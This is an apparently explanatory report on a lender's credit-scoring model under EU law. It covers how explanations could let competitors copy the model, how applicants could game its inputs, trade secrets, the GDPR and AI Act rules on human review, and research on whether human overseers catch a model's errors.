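| €3,000 | 0 | 0 | 620 | €100 of income is worth 4 points |
| €2,000 | 5 | 0 | 610 | A year in the job is worth 6 points |
| €2,000 | 0 | 1 | 540 | A missed payment costs 40 points |

The constant is 580 − 20 × 4, or 500. Four applications that differed only in income would not have been enough, because they would give no information about the other two weights. A scorecard with 40 inputs would take 41 applications to work out.

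Hiding the scores and sending only decisions slows the competitor down. If the cut-off is 620, someone new to a job with no missed payments needs a monthly income of €3,000, someone with five years in the job needs €2,250, and someone new with one missed payment needs €4,000. The competitor can find each of these limits to within about €10 in ten applications by halving the range of possible incomes each time. After some 30 applications, it knows that a missed payment counts as much as €1,000 of monthly income. It can then copy every decision without knowing how many points a missed payment is worth.

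Explanations make a scoring model much faster to copy. In a linear score, SHAP gives each input a contribution of *w*(*x* − *m*), where *w* is the input's weight, *x* is the applicant's value and *m* is the average value in the comparison group. Subtracting one applicant's contribution from another's removes *m*, and dividing the result by the difference between their values gives *w*. Two full explanations can therefore reveal every weight, even with 40 inputs, if the two applicants differ on all of them.

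Researchers have copied real models in similar ways. In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues attacked commercial services that returned a confidence value with each prediction. They used 1,150 queries to reconstruct a decision tree trained on German credit data. In 2019 Smitha Milli and colleagues studied explanations that show how steeply the output changes with each input. For a linear model, one such explanation lists all the weights. They proved that an attacker can also use these explanations to recover a simple kind of neural network, and their practical attacks needed far fewer queries than attacks that used predictions alone.

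The lender's several hundred trees are harder to copy. The earlier example of two lenders showed that different models can give Ana the same attribution, so a single attribution can't identify a model whose inputs interact. Even if each of 40 inputs had only one cutoff, the trees could split applicants into more than a trillion groups and treat each differently.

The trees can still be copied. In 2025 Awa Khouna and colleagues described a method that uses counterfactuals to reproduce tree-based models exactly, given enough queries. A competitor could also make a rough copy by collecting many answers and training its own model on them. Both approaches are much easier if the attacker can choose the queries freely. But Ana gets only one letter about one real application, and sending a lender hundreds of invented applications could amount to fraud.

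The lender should therefore limit queries, as Huang and Grote suggest, but need not withhold Ana's reasons. She scored 54 points below the average applicant and missed the cut-off by 24, so her letter also reveals that the average applicant passes by 30, though a competitor could do very little with that.

### When disclosure invites gaming

The lender worries that applicants will use what they learn to pass without becoming safer borrowers. Whether this happens depends on the input. If people clear their debts because they know that debts lower their score, they become less likely to default, and the lender should welcome it. Other inputs are only signs of default risk, and changing them would not help anyone repay. For example, Tobias Berg and colleagues studied about 250,000 purchases at a German online shop and reported in 2020 that customers who typed their names and addresses entirely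 in lower case were more than twice as likely to default.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 applicants close to the cut-off, 700 use capitals and have an 8% risk of default, while 300 use only lower case and have a 12% risk. With its usual profits and losses, the lender earns an average of €60 on each applicant it approves from the first group and loses an average of €160 on each from the second.

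| What happens | Who gets a loan | Lender's result |
|---|---|---|
| The lender keeps its rule about capitals secret | The 700 who use capitals | €42,000 profit |
| It publishes the rule, and everyone uses capitals | All 1,000 | €6,000 loss |
| The 300 have debts instead, learn that these count against them, and clear them, which cuts their risk to 8% | All 1,000 | €60,000 profit |

Some inputs can't be gamed. Ana can't change her age or undo a payment she missed last spring, so telling her how much each counts does no harm. She could lie about her income, but the lender should check that by asking for payslips. The legal scholars Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argued in 2019 that people can game algorithms in far fewer situations than companies suggest, even after substantial disclosure.

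It can be hard to tell which inputs are only signs. People who have lived at one address for years may default less because their lives are steadier. If so, staying put to gain points would not make Ana safer. Or moving may be expensive enough to cause defaults. Past records show that long residence and fewer defaults go together, but not why. John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt showed in 2020 that designing a score that encourages real improvement requires solving this kind of causal problem. A lender that claims gaming would hurt it should therefore have evidence about the particular input, such as a trial in which some applicants learn the rule and others don't.

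Secrecy is also a weak defence if applicants can easily fake the input. Brokers who handle hundreds of applications will eventually notice the pattern and sell the advice, so the people who benefit will be those who can afford one. The lender would often do better to replace the input. In any case, the credit directive lets the lender judge people on their economic circumstances, and it is hard to argue that typing habits are one of them.

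### The lender's variables, weights and training data

Suppose the supplier writes that "all information about the system is a trade secret". The lender should ask it to make the claim item by item:

| Item | Is it secret and valuable? | What Ana needs | What she can get instead of the whole item |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of variables | Mostly not, since applicants fill in many of them on the form. Combinations that the supplier devised may be | To know which facts about her counted | The facts in plain language, without the formulas that combine them |
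| Weights (in the trees, their questions and numbers) | Probably, if the supplier has guarded them | To know how her facts led to the refusal, and that this account is true | Her own attribution and a rerun with corrected data, with an expert or authority checking the file |
| Training data | Probably, because collecting it took years of lending | To know whether it is accurate and includes people like her | A description with numbers for each group, and an auditor's findings from inspecting the records |

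The GDPR would normally stop the supplier from publishing the training data even if it were not a trade secret, because the data consists of other borrowers' financial records.

The claim that the weights are a trade secret would be much weaker for a scorecard, because two full explanations could reveal them all. The supplier might still make it, but it could hardly expect to keep the weights from competitors while the lender sends out 2,000 letters a year, so a lender that uses a scorecard may as well show Ana the points.

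The lender should settle all this before it signs the contract. If it agrees to keep everything about the software confidential, it could breach the contract by sending Ana an accurate letter, or breach the GDPR by sending her a vague one.

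## When the law requires a human

Ana's last question was whether a person could review her case. The GDPR gives her the right to such a review, and European legislators have written rules of this kind since the 1970s.

### From France's 1978 law to the AI Act

In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed a French government plan, known as SAFARI, to link the state's files on its citizens through a single identity number. The outcry led to the data protection law of January 1978. Its second article barred courts from judging anyone's behaviour on the basis of a computer-generated personality profile. Public bodies and companies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision. The third let people learn and dispute the information and reasoning that a computer had used against them. Legislators therefore treated human involvement and explanation as separate protections from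 the start.

The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended the rule on decisions to every member state and named creditworthiness as an example. Before its adoption, the European Commission warned that a computer's result can look so objective that a human decision-maker gives it too much weight. But the directive covered only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a decision by a clerk who always deferred to the computer could arguably fall outside the rule. Article 22 of the GDPR replaced the directive's version in 2018 and kept the word "solely".

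Article 14 of the AI Act comes from a different tradition, in which engineers have long designed aircraft and power stations so that operators can supervise them and take over. The Act regulates high-risk AI much as EU law regulates dangerous products. Article 14 concerns whether people can effectively supervise the system that scores everyone, whereas Article 22 concerns whether a person takes part in the decision about Ana.

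### What a person adds to a perfect explanation

Supporters of these rules want a person to catch errors, respect the applicant's dignity, hear her side and take responsibility for the outcome. Suppose the lender sends Ana a complete and accurate explanation, but no employee will discuss it with her.

The explanation would help her catch the error in her file, and software could correct it. The lender could offer an online form that checks her bank statement against the bank's records, removes the missed payment and rescores her. But a form can deal only with errors that its designers foresaw. Another applicant may really have missed a payment, because her bank had frozen her account by mistake. The record is accurate, so there is nothing to correct, but an employee could see immediately that the missed payment is no sign that she is unreliable.

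A hearing lets Ana give information to the lender, so an explanation from the lender does not replace one. A language model could now read her reply and adjust her score, which might be enough if the point of a hearing is to collect facts the lender lacks. But it would not satisfy someone who thinks Ana is owed the attention of a person she might persuade.

The argument from dignity is that an institution shouldn't treat people as entries in a table when it makes serious decisions about them. Giving Ana reasons partly meets this demand, because it treats her as someone who can assess them. Some people will still object that only another person can show her respect. But a clerk who adds up her points without looking at her file pays her no more attention than the software does, so the argument supports careful consideration and not merely the presence of an employee.

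Responsibility depends least on having a person in each decision. The explanation does not identify who will answer for a mistake, but the GDPR already makes the lender answerable, whether an employee or a program refused the loan. Adding an employee can obscure who is responsible. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) cites researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a largely automated system fails. A loan officer who signs 2,000 refusals a year may take the blame in this way, even though the supplier designed the model and the managers chose the cut-off.

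### The case against a right to a human decision

The legal scholar Aziz Huq argued in 2020 that none of these grounds justifies a general right to a human decision. People make mistakes, hide their motives and treat similar cases differently. Huq instead proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would require institutions to test their systems for accuracy and unfairness and to correct any problems they find.

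The evidence on prediction supports part of this argument. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reported that human experts did clearly better than statistical formulas in only eight of 136 studies in medicine and psychology. A better model also helps everyone it scores, not only the people who ask for human review.

But a well-calibrated model would not protect Ana from a false entry in her file. Calibration means that about 20% of the applicants given a 20% risk of default do default. The lender's model can meet that standard while treating Ana as someone who missed a payment, because one wrong record hardly affects the average.

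Huq's argument is much stronger against requiring a person to decide every case than against letting people appeal to one. The lender can use the trees for the first decision and have an employee reconsider a refusal when the applicant asks. The employee still needs a good reason to reverse the refusal, such as a bank statement proving that Ana paid on time, because approving refused applicants at random would lose the lender money.

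### What Article 22 requires of the lender

The GDPR's recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a solely automated decision, so Article 22 covers Ana's case. Although the article describes a right, the Court of Justice treats it as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. The lender may automate the decision only if this is necessary for a contract with Ana, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented.

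A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let Ana obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the outcome, and must consider all the relevant data, including anything new that Ana provides. The authorities also warn that a company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee routinely apply the computer's result.

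The Consumer Credit Directive, as written into her country's law, gives Ana a second route. It defines human intervention as the right to get an explanation, express her view and ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision. Explanation is part of human intervention here because a borrower who doesn't know the reasons for a refusal has little to say to the reviewer. Ana would have this right even if a loan officer had taken part in the refusal.

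The contract exception depends on what "necessary" means. If a loan officer spent 15 minutes on each of the lender's 10,000 applications, the work would take 2,500 hours a year and cost €100,000 at €40 an hour. If the officer decided only the 2,000 applications that the trees would refuse, it would cost €20,000. The lender earns €1.91 million a year with the trees, so it would struggle to show that it can't afford to involve a person.

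The lender could reply that applicants want an answer within minutes and that officers are less consistent than software. The 2018 guidelines accept volume as a reason in some cases, such as when a job advertisement attracts tens of thousands of applications. But the lender receives about 40 applications per working day, which a small team could handle.

### When a score is already the decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a German applicant, identified as OQ, after receiving a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency to disclose the data it held and to delete an entry that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied scores and that the lenders made the decisions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had taken a similar view of scoring in 2014.

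The Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

The Court's main concern was that the applicant, OQ, could be left unable to get an explanation of the score. If only the lender counted as making a decision, OQ could demand an explanation only from the lender, which did not know how the agency had calculated the score. The agency knew, but it could reply that it had made no decision.

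The judgment prevents companies from avoiding Article 22 just by placing an employee between the score and the refusal, but it does not specify how much influence the score may have. A lender's officers are almost certainly drawing strongly on the score if they approve three in every 100 applicants with low scores, and probably aren't if they approve 40 after examining payslips and speaking to the applicants, but a lender between those figures has to guess.

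Ana's lender runs the trees itself, so it has made the decision whichever test applies. If the supplier ran them on its own computers and sold the scores, the supplier could be making an automated decision too, and would need its own exception. A scoring agency can't assume that the lender's contract with the applicant provides one. In OQ's case, the Court left the German court to decide whether a national law on scoring provided an exception.

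### Uber's deactivated drivers

In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a challenge by four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its systems flagged suspected fraud. Although Uber had human reviewers, the court found that it had not shown meaningful human intervention for three of the drivers. According to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026), Uber had not heard the drivers or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

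In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over decisions in which it found no human involvement at all. The case began with a 2020 complaint by the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority CNIL, the Dutch finding covers temporary deactivations of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The suspected fraud included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them.

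Uber disputes the finding and said it would appeal. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and let drivers challenge suspensions, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). That figure covers one year and one reason for deactivation, while the fine covers five years and also covers cases of suspected fraud.

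The parties disagree about whether an employee made the permanent deactivation decisions, which internal records should show. For temporary suspensions, the legal question is whether they have the "legal or similarly significant" effects that Article 22 requires. The authority stresses that a deactivated driver immediately loses all income from the platform. Uber's argument that suspensions are brief is stronger for one lasting an hour than for one lasting a week, and a later review comes too late to help a driver pay rent due during the suspension.

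### Supervising the system under Articles 14 and 26

Article 14 requires the supplier to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The supplier can build the necessary measures into the software or specify measures for the lender to take. Article 14(4) lists five abilities that the people in charge of oversight must have, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

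| Ability | What it could mean at the lender |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results | Knowing that scores are unreliable for short credit histories, and noticing a sudden rise in refusals |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong | Reading the applicant's file before looking at the score |
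| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing that 596 is an estimate of default risk, not a judgment of character |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Approving Ana despite her score |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | Suspending automatic refusals and holding applications until engineers find the fault |

The first and third abilities depend on information and explanation. The last two also depend on authority, which a manual cannot provide. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric traits, Article 14(5) also normally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

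Article 26 contains the lender's side of the arrangement. As a deployer, it must:

- follow the supplier's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in the work;
- make sure the input data is relevant and representative enough, as far as it controls that data;
- monitor the system, tell the supplier and the authorities about risks and serious incidents, and suspend use if the system may be dangerous;
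- keep the logs it controls;
- tell workers and their representatives before using such a system on them;
- tell people when it uses the system to make decisions about them, or to help make them;
- use the supplier's information for its data protection impact assessment, and cooperate with the authorities.

Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law. Public authorities must also register their use, and police who search recorded footage for a face must meet further conditions.

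For credit scoring, both articles start to apply in December 2027, and the lender's existing trees may remain exempt after that. Even when it applies, Article 14 gives Ana no right to have anyone look at her case. It might protect her from a faulty system without her knowing, but she would have to use the GDPR or the credit directive to get a review.

### A gate and a switch

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, explain why Article 14 may nevertheless protect people better than a signature on every decision. They classify human involvement by its causal role. A person "in the loop" is a necessary part of the decision, while a person "on the loop" stands outside it and can change or stop a process that would otherwise run by itself.

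A gate and a switch differ in what happens if the person does nothing. If Ana's refusal email waits until a loan officer clicks "confirm", the officer is a gate, because no email leaves while the officer is at lunch. Suppose instead that the email leaves after two hours unless the officer stops it. The officer may sit at the same desk and read the same file, but now has a switch, because the email will go out even if the officer is at lunch.

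Neither position guarantees protection. An officer who confirms every refusal without reading the file is in the loop but does not supervise the system. For Baum and Laux, a person with a switch provides human oversight only if they are also prepared and able to monitor the system and intervene in ways that substantially reduce its risks.

Suppose a data feed starts recording every salary as zero. An officer who checks refusals one by one sees applicants with no income, so each refusal looks correct. A supervisor who watches the totals sees refusals rise from about eight a day to 24. The daily number would usually vary by only two or three by chance, so the supervisor could reasonably stop the system that afternoon.

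But the supervisor would not notice Ana's case, because one wrongly recorded payment does not affect the daily total. The lender therefore needs both supervision, which works better against faults that affect many people, and individual review, which is better for faults in a single file.

People can also use a switch at different times. The supervisor could hold the day's refusals until the evening and check them before the emails leave, when Ana's result could still change. Reviewing the logs every month would help only later applicants. The lender could also set limits in advance, for example by preventing the trees from refusing anyone whose salary field is zero or blank. Baum and Laux expect advance limits to matter most for systems that act too quickly for anyone to watch.

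At a small lender, the officer who confirms refusals may also be the only person available to supervise the trees. Baum and Laux warn that this officer may lack the distance to criticise a process they are part of. They suggest that someone independent review the overall pattern, and that the software show the officer when their judgment differs from an independent benchmark. An officer who has worked with the scores for years may also have learned to judge risk from them, in which case the officer's agreement is weak evidence that a score is right.

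The paper analyses concepts and legal wording, so it does not measure how well either arrangement works. The contrast it draws between the two articles is also weaker in court than in the legal text. Baum and Laux argue that, under the wording of Article 22, it matters only whether a person was present, but the Amsterdam judges examined what Uber's reviewers knew and what they could change.

A supervisor who could have stopped Ana's refusal but let it through took no part in making it. The lender could therefore comply with Article 14 and still be making solely automated decisions under Article 22. Those decisions need an exception and a route to human review.

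### When officials can't explain the system

France's parliament amended a 1978 law to let public authorities make individual decisions by algorithm alone. In June 2018 the Constitutional Council accepted this, but only with safeguards, including a requirement that the decisions be explained.

The authority must state in the decision that it used an algorithm, and must describe the algorithm's main features on request. If it can't reveal how the algorithm works without breaching a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. The person must be able to appeal to the authority, which may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone. A court must also be able to review the decision. Fully automated decisions may not use sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

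The Council added that officials must control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled their case. It concluded that an authority can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. An official might otherwise have to justify a refusal while knowing only the rules that applied before the algorithm changed them.

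This still allows some machine learning. The lender's trees learned from past borrowers, but they stay the same until the supplier releases a new version. A French authority that used such trees and approved each version would comply with the ban on self-revising rules. It would still have to explain in detail how several hundred trees produced a particular result, which may be harder than controlling the updates.

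Explanation and human control are partial substitutes here, because an authority may remove the person only if it can still explain the decision. But the ruling's limits apply only to decisions based solely on an algorithm, so an authority could keep a self-revising system if an official took part in each decision, even if the official understood the system no better than anyone else. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials who could not see the algorithm's inputs did not protect the families. Anyone who adds a person to avoid the duty to explain should have to show what that person can assess.

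The ruling binds public authorities in France, not private lenders. The lender could still adopt the ruling's test by refusing to automate any decision that its staff could not explain afterwards.

### What other laws require of the person

Rules elsewhere differ in how much influence a machine must have before the law requires a person, and in what that person has to do:

| Rule | What triggers the duty | What the person must be able to do |
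|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189, from 1 January 2027 | Technology that materially influences a consequential decision, including one about a loan, with an adverse outcome | Carry out a meaningful review and reconsider the decision, if the consumer asks |
| California's privacy regulations, from 1 January 2027 for automated decisions | Technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in a significant decision | Interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and make or change the decision; without such a person, special duties apply |
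| California SB 947, from 1 July 2027 | An employer primarily relies on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker | Corroborate the output with other evidence |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Intervene if the person asks, after giving them a chance to make their case |
| Dutch guidance on GDPR Article 22, July 2025 | An organisation wants human intervention to take a decision outside Article 22 | Contribute meaningfully, with enough time, a usable system and a suitable process |

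Colorado's law has the broadest trigger for lending. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), defines the technology to include scores that "guide, or assist" a decision. An applicant refused a loan could therefore ask for a review even if a loan officer had read her file carefully, as long as the officer gave real weight to the score. She could also request her data, have factual errors corrected and get a plain description of the technology's role within 30 days. But the law gives her no new right to sue, and until 2030 the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed before taking the company to court.

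Under California's privacy regulations, the same careful officer would keep the decision outside the special rules. Without such an officer, consumers would generally be entitled to notice, information about the decision and a way to opt out. In many cases, a business can avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. The rules therefore encourage companies to provide a competent person, but also to present an ordinary clerk as one.

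The researcher Ben Wagner named this risk "quasi-automation" in 2019, meaning that people merely rubber-stamp a machine's decisions. California's SB 947 is meant to prevent it in the workplace by requiring the reviewer to look beyond the output. According to SmarterArticles, which draws on law firms' summaries, the evidence can include personnel records, work samples, colleagues' reviews and interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't confirm the output, or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it.

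A lender could adopt the same rule by requiring an officer to find support for a refusal in documents that the trees did not use. The rule fails if the supporting evidence comes from the same source. For example, a manager's evaluation of a warehouse worker does not corroborate a low productivity score if the manager wrote it while looking at that score. SB 947 also leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, with penalties of up to $500 per violation, which may matter little to a large employer.

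The UK has moved away from the EU's approach. Its 2025 Act replaced the general restriction in the British version of Article 22 with permission to automate significant decisions if the organisation offers safeguards. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data. A British lender no longer has to show that automating its refusals is necessary, but it must still tell the applicant about the decision, let her respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request.

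The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warns in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) that human intervention must not be merely symbolic, and that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the outcome. It offers questions to help make human involvement meaningful, grouped under people, technology and design, process, and governance. The lender would check an officer's training, what the screen displays, when the officer sees the score and who checks the officer's work. The questions are meant as practical help, so following the guidance does not guarantee that a court will find the involvement meaningful.

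### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed changing Article 22, in the part of the Digital Omnibus that deals with data. The AI part became law in July 2026, but the data part has not. The proposal would let a company argue that an automated decision was necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. It would also turn the right not to be subject to such decisions into a list of conditions under which companies may make them.

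Under the change, the lender's automation could count as necessary even if an officer could handle the applications for €100,000 a year. Ana would lose one argument that a person should have decided her case initially, but she would keep the right to human intervention afterwards. The Commission presents the change as a clarification, and it would remove a real uncertainty, because companies can't easily tell how practical a human alternative must be before it counts against them.

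Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec of the European Trade Union Institute tested the proposal against earlier cases. Turki reports their conclusion that Uber would have had a stronger case against the four drivers, because it could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with them. The institute represents workers' interests, but the conclusion follows from the proposal's wording. Uber would still have had to provide human intervention when drivers contested a deactivation.

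The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, has resisted part of the change. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22's structure from an early compromise text. The Council's later draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), rewrote the article but again described it as a right. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October.

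A joint draft report by two European Parliament committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Parliament will probably settle its position in February 2027 (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026), and negotiations with the Council can't begin before then. Article 22 therefore still applies in its 2018 form, and the lender must be able to justify refusing Ana without human involvement.

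## How to test whether human oversight works

Suppose the lender replaces its trees with the scorecard and has a loan officer review all 2,000 refusals before the emails go out. It can then truthfully tell Ana that a person confirmed her refusal. How much this protects her depends on how many wrong refusals the officer catches and how many correct ones the officer overturns. The AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, but it prescribes no test for measuring either number.

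### What an overseer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that judges human oversight by whether it makes harm from a system less likely and less severe. An officer who reads every file but prevents no harm fails this standard. The framework grew out of a 2025 meeting at Dagstuhl, a German seminar centre for computer science, where researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law discussed what makes oversight effective.

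The framework has three preconditions for noticing a problem and two for acting on it. Signs of the problem must be available to the overseer, who must detect them and interpret them correctly. The overseer must then be able to intervene, and a workable intervention must exist. To meet these conditions, the loan officer needs information, competence, time, authority and motive.

| Need | What the officer should have | How the lender could fail to provide it |
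|---|---|---|
| Information | The application and the records behind it | The screen shows only the score |
| Competence | Knowledge of how the scorecard tends to go wrong | Nobody mentions that scores are unreliable for short credit histories |
| Time | Long enough to check a doubtful record | The officer has half an hour a day for eight refusals, or under four minutes each |
| Authority | Power to approve a loan despite the score | A manager must sign off every reversal but no confirmation |
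| Motive | A reason to look for errors | The officer gets the blame when a reversed refusal ends in default |

Tests of oversight can easily overlook the reviewer's motives. The lender finds out if a loan officer approves someone who defaults, but nobody finds out if the officer confirms the refusal of someone who would have repaid. An officer who wants to avoid trouble will therefore confirm nearly everything. Gaube and colleagues also warn about productivity targets that reward staff for accepting a system's output quickly.

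Researchers tried out their template for planning oversight on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, writing down everyone's role exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave problems to the other. The exercise shows that the template helps people plan oversight, but it did not measure whether overseers who have everything they need catch more errors.

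### Following the machine and ignoring it

Automation bias can be severe even among specialists. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). More experienced radiologists did better but still made many errors. The paper also describes a 2022 experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

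Other people err in the opposite direction and override a program when they shouldn't. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews evidence from American courts, where judges had full authority to override a risk-assessment program. They often detained defendants whom it had recommended for release, and many treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better, overriding many of their program's errors.

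The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment much closer to the lender's situation. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, which represented work, and decided how much of an investment's proceeds to send back to the lender, which represented repaying a loan.

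The researchers then trained models to predict how applicants would perform. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score, and they favoured men and Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality. 1,411 human resources and banking professionals then each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third worked alone, a third had advice from a fair model and a third from a generic one. Their pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed.

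The professionals followed the generic models as readily as the fair ones. Those who worked alone tended to favour women. With a fair model this preference disappeared, and with a generic model it turned into discrimination against women. The generic models also led to discrimination against Italians. Yet participants were free to reject the advice, the researchers had warned them that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each applicant's gender affected the grade.

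Even when a model graded one applicant much higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Although participants mostly ignored the advice, it still made their decisions more discriminatory.

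In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy design team, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. The experiment was artificial, since nobody's home or job was at stake, and a real loan officer may worry more about breaking the law. Still, the results suggest that an on-screen warning is a weak safeguard.

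### What a person adds to a good model

Overseers may still be worth having if people and machines together decide better than either does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each result as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but they did worse, by 0.23, than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

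The losses came from decision tasks, where the figure was −0.27. For creative tasks it was +0.19, but with so few results that this may be chance. It mattered even more who was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. In one set of experiments, the AI was equally accurate at two tasks and people were not:

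| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI. People who could barely spot fake reviews overruled an AI that was better at it than they were. Statistical formulas usually predict at least as well as experts, so a loan officer who just estimates Ana's risk again will probably also struggle to tell when to overrule the AI.

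Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies. They collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35. The team checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand, so some errors may remain. It also excluded simple predictive models, so the 2024 figures are a better guide to a scorecard. Still, both analyses found effects in the same directions, using almost entirely separate sets of studies.

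The combination did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task. This is only an association, but it fits the lender's case. The scorecard can estimate risk while the officer checks the records for errors and listens to what the applicant has to add, which gives the officer information the scorecard lacks. In the hotel experiment, by contrast, people and the AI judged the same reviews.

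### When an explanation makes advice more persuasive

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret a system's output correctly. Several experiments suggest that a clearer model or a better explanation can make them worse at this.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, had 3,800 people estimate apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Both groups saw the same predictions, but only one also saw the model's formula. In the New York version, the formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to that price than people who could not.

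Those who saw a formula with only two inputs were the best at predicting the model's output, but understanding the model didn't help them notice its mistake. The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment. When they added a note about the odd layout, the difference between the groups nearly disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected mistakes better in an experiment where they first made their own estimates. The lender could use both ideas by having the officer judge each file before seeing the score and having software flag unusual combinations of facts.

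Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with written explanations. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, they asked 240 people whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. Participants got advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Three car experts had determined the correct answers. Some participants saw only the AI's overall advice, while others also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the technical details. Half of each group also got explanations.

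| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Followed the AI when it was right | Overruled the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 61.8% | 68% | 44% |
| Overall advice, explained | 63.9% | 72% | 40% |
| Overall advice and separate assessments | 63.1% | 72% | 36% |
| Overall advice and separate assessments, all explained | 66.9% | 77% | 35% |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions, which the researchers call appropriate reliance, by 2.1 percentage points without the separate assessments and by 3.8 with them. Participants scored higher because they followed the AI more often and it was usually right, not because they got better at telling good advice from bad. A participant who always agreed with the AI would have scored 75% and caught none of its errors.

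Participants overruled correct advice in 20.8% of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%. These figures make their judgement look worse than it was, because correct advice was three times as common. They rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice, so they could tell the two apart to some extent, but not well enough for their interventions to help overall.

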